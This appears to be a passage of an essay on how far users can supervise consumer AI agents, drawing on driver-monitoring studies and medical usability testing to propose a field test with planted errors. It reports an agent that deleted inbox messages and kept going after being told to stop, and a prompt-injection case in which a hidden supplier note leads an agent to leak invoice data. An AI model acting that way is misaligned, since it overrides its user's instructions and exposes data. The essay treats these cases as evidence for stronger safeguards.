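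Many people may not want an agent to make payments by itself. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. An agent that fills the basket and leaves the payment to the user would suit most respondents.

Software outside the agent has to enforce these restrictions. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and kept going after she told it to stop. If the agent's account could read and draft email but not delete it, the agent could not have deleted the messages, though she would have had to clear out the inbox herself.

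With delayed execution, the designer must decide what happens when the delay ends. A routine email can go out after ten minutes unless the user objects. A transfer to a new bank account should lapse unless the user confirms it, because otherwise the design again assumes that the user was watching.

### Keeping drivers' eyes on the road

Many manufacturers now watch the driver with a camera, because a Level 2 car needs an attentive driver long before it would stop by itself. In one of the two Ford crashes, in San Antonio, the system classified the driver as attentive when he was not. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, he looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. None of his looks at the road was long enough for him to recognise the stationary car, but the NTSB found that each one reset the countdown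 to the next alert.

The San Antonio driver had received two alerts in the last 30 seconds and had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of those seconds. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The car must detect when glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. A system that met this standard would probably have warned the driver again.

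In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position, the camera system consistently classed looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. Better cameras may fix this, but they still can't detect whether a driver looking at a hazard expects the car to deal with it, as many of the Chalmers drivers did.

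Drivers also learn how to satisfy a monitoring system. Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. The participants received 90 minutes of training and then drove a Tesla for a month. The car checked whether the driver was moving the steering wheel and issued 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every 3 miles. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

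*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the warnings escalated and then go back to what they were doing. A company that counted only escalated warnings would have wrongly reported a large improvement.

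The car's last resort was to slow down and lock the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them to the same driver, so the first few lockouts apparently did little to change that driver's behavior. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* notes that drivers who get many alerts are probably the ones who would benefit most from monitoring. They lose that benefit if the monitor annoys them into switching it off.

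Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI*. The 27 drivers they studied covered 354,768 miles with a Level 2 system over 14 months, responded quickly to alerts and showed no sign of getting used to them. This need not contradict the Tesla study, whose drivers also responded faster over time. A quick response shows that the alert worked, but not that the driver watches the road between alerts.

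In BMW's test, the researchers made the car drift out of its lane only when the driver was paying attention. All 18 drivers with usable video began steering within 1.5 seconds, even without a warning, and Witt and colleagues concluded that attentive drivers can control such errors. Yet 8 of the 18 said afterwards that the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving. A customer who believes that may not stay attentive for long, and the test could not measure how often customers would be looking away when the car drifts.

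Another way to keep drivers engaged is to let them do some of the steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars that accept small steering corrections were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are self-reports, and people who like to steer may choose such cars. Still, the result fits the Chalmers experiment, in which none of the drivers who were already steering crashed.

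Users of AI agents could probably satisfy a supervision requirement such as OpenAI's "watch mode" much as the Tesla drivers did, by showing at the right moment that they are present.

### Fewer and clearer decisions

The user of an agent can make one larger decision instead of watching constantly. For example, they can approve or refuse a plan, and Claude Code users refuse plans far more often than single actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in planning and execution with 248 people on six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. Users improved the results when the plan was flawed. But they trusted wrong outcomes when plans seemed plausible, and their changes sometimes made a plan worse. Being involved also took considerable mental effort and made users less confident in their decisions.

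Approving a plan can't catch an error that arises while the agent carries it out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv". When the agent asks to send the file to the auditor, the recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless. The user can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

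Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
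| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, that difference could easily be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two prompts.

The best prompt also took twice as long as the plain one and led people to wrongly refuse more requests. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and that people behave as they did in the experiment. Replacing the plain prompt with the best one would stop 0.6 more unsafe actions on average, but block 58 more legitimate ones and add 4.7 hours. Designers should save such prompts for the few decisions with serious consequences. Real users encounter unsafe requests so rarely that they would probably catch a smaller share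 of them than the volunteers did.

The consequence display can warn users only about violations that the software behind it detects, which was 89.2% of them in a separate test. When the researchers let the software block actions by itself, the share of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

### How medicine tests products for lay users

Medical regulators have long had to decide whether people without training can safely use a product at home. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes validation testing at the end of a device's development. People representing the intended users carry out the important tasks with the finished device, and the manufacturer looks for mistakes that could cause harm and the reasons for them.

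Rules for testing medical devices address weaknesses in the tests of cars and agents. If both professionals and lay people will use a device, the manufacturer must treat them as separate groups, and its own employees should not take part, according to RegDesk, a company that tracks medical regulation. Participants should also get only the training that real users would get. If they are trained, the manufacturer should leave enough time before the test for them to forget some of the training.

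The FDA expects at least 15 participants in each group. That is enough to find common problems but not to measure rare ones. A mistake that 10% of users make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, while a mistake that 1% make has a 14% chance. Some manufacturers don't have to submit their results, but the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) notes that under the FDA's latest guidance they should still keep them, and inspectors may ask to see them.

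A drug company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter may also have to run an actual-use trial. Participants read the label, decide for themselves whether the drug suits them, take it home and use it without supervision for weeks or months. Some drugs fail at this stage. In 2005 and 2007, FDA advisers voted against over-the-counter sales of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, partly because many consumers misjudged whether it was right for them.

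These trials also show that what people report can be unreliable. In the trial for Opill, the first daily contraceptive pill sold without a prescription in the United States, nearly 30% of participants reported taking more pills than the researchers had given them. The FDA still approved it in 2023. An agent's logs would be more reliable than a diary, if they record what the agent did.

### Letting the device make the hard judgement

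Automated external defibrillators, which give an electric shock to someone whose heart has stopped pumping properly, show how well lay people can do when a device requires little of them. The machine reads the heart rhythm through two pads and decides whether a shock would help, which is the hard part. The user switches it on, sticks the pads where the pictures show, keeps everybody clear and presses a button if prompted. The machine will not give a shock unless the rhythm warrants one.

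Researchers in Seattle compared schoolchildren with professionals in a mock cardiac arrest. The study included 15 children, aged 11 to 12, and 22 ambulance technicians or paramedics, according to Safelincs' *defibrillator use by children*. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock and the professionals took 67, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *The Shocking Truth*. Everyone in both groups placed the pads acceptably.

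Both accounts call the children untrained, but Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly* says they had received one minute of instruction, which is still far less than a paramedic's training. A real emergency would also be more frightening, and the children did not have to realise they needed a defibrillator or find one. But a bystander who is 23 seconds slower than a paramedic can save minutes because they are already there.

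An approval prompt for a shell command asks untrained users to make a technical judgment, like a defibrillator that shows a bystander the heart trace and asks whether to give a shock. It would be better for the software to check whether a command could destroy data or leak a password, and to ask users only about things they know, such as whether they agreed to pay a builder $2,000.

The comparison is limited because doctors largely agree on which heart rhythms call for a shock, whereas the right action for an agent often depends on what its user wants. No device can make all of those judgements for users, so somebody has to measure how well they make the rest.

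### A test for consumer agents

The company should recruit people who have chosen to use such an agent, exclude its own staff, and give participants only the instructions that come with the product. Participants should include beginners, older people and people with disabilities, who may cope much less well than the average user. Participants would use the agent for their own email, shopping and paperwork for at least a month, because the Tesla drivers' behaviour changed noticeably over four weeks.

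After the agent had taken many correct actions, each participant would face one planted error. As in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, the planted action would never actually happen. For example, the agent might ask to pay $480 for a $48 kettle, and the software would block the payment even if the user approved it. Other participants would get a silent failure, such as a wrong date in a form, and the test would record whether they corrected it before it would have done harm.

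The researchers should choose the type and timing of each error at random. Success varied so much between tasks in the programming experiment that a company choosing its own errors could get almost any result it wanted. Random timing would also show whether people become less careful with use.

The main result is the catch rate, but it means little without the rate of false refusals. The company should report both rates overall and for the weakest group. Suppose 270 experienced users catch 60% of the errors and 30 beginners catch 10%. The overall rate is 55%, from which a beginner could learn almost nothing about their own chances. By giving the same errors to its professional testers, the company could measure directly how much their results overstate what customers can do.

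### How many users are enough?

If a share p of all customers would fail the test, the chance that none of n randomly chosen users fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If nobody fails, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 users and no failures, the company can be fairly confident the true failure rate is below about 1%. With only 15 users, as in the Seattle schoolchildren's case, the bound is 18%. Each failure in the test raises the number of users needed to establish the same bound.

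| Failures in the test | Users needed to show a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

In the experiments on agents, people missed between a quarter and most of the errors, so no company should expect 300 people to catch 300 errors. The 1% target makes sense for the whole product if a failure means an error that would have caused lasting harm despite the user, the automatic checks, the spending limits and the undo function. For the users alone, the company should estimate the catch rate rather than try to put a bound on it. With 300 users and a catch rate near 50%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

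The calculation applies separately to each group. If only 30 of the 300 users are beginners and none of them fails, the bound for beginners is still nearly 10%. To lower it to 1%, the company would need to test 300 beginners with no failures. Testing 30 people with ten planted errors each is not a substitute for testing 300 people. If 5% of customers approve everything, a sample of 30 has a 21% chance of including none of them, however many errors each person sees. People who have found one planted error will also look out for the next.

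A 1% failure rate is still far too high for something like losing a family's savings. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 users without a failure, so for such harms it has to rely on restricted access and limits that it can test without people. A major update can change which errors the agent makes, and the company may then have to repeat the test. It could do this more cheaply by first releasing the update to a small share of its customers, with their consent.

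Consent is the main ethical difficulty. Participants need to know that the company may stage errors, but knowing this will make them more watchful, so the catch rate will probably be somewhat higher than in ordinary use. One compromise is to tell them at the start that tests may happen during the month and to explain everything afterwards. The company would also have to protect the private messages in its logs, keep the planted errors away from anything urgent or medical, and make sure no false message reaches another person. Somebody must be able to stop the trial if the agent makes a serious unplanned mistake.

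A carmaker could not run such a test with owners driving alone, because software cannot undo a swerve into the next lane. It has to use a simulator, a test track or a trained driver with a second set of pedals. A company that sells agents can stage a faulty payment so that no money moves, which lets it test ordinary customers under far more realistic conditions.
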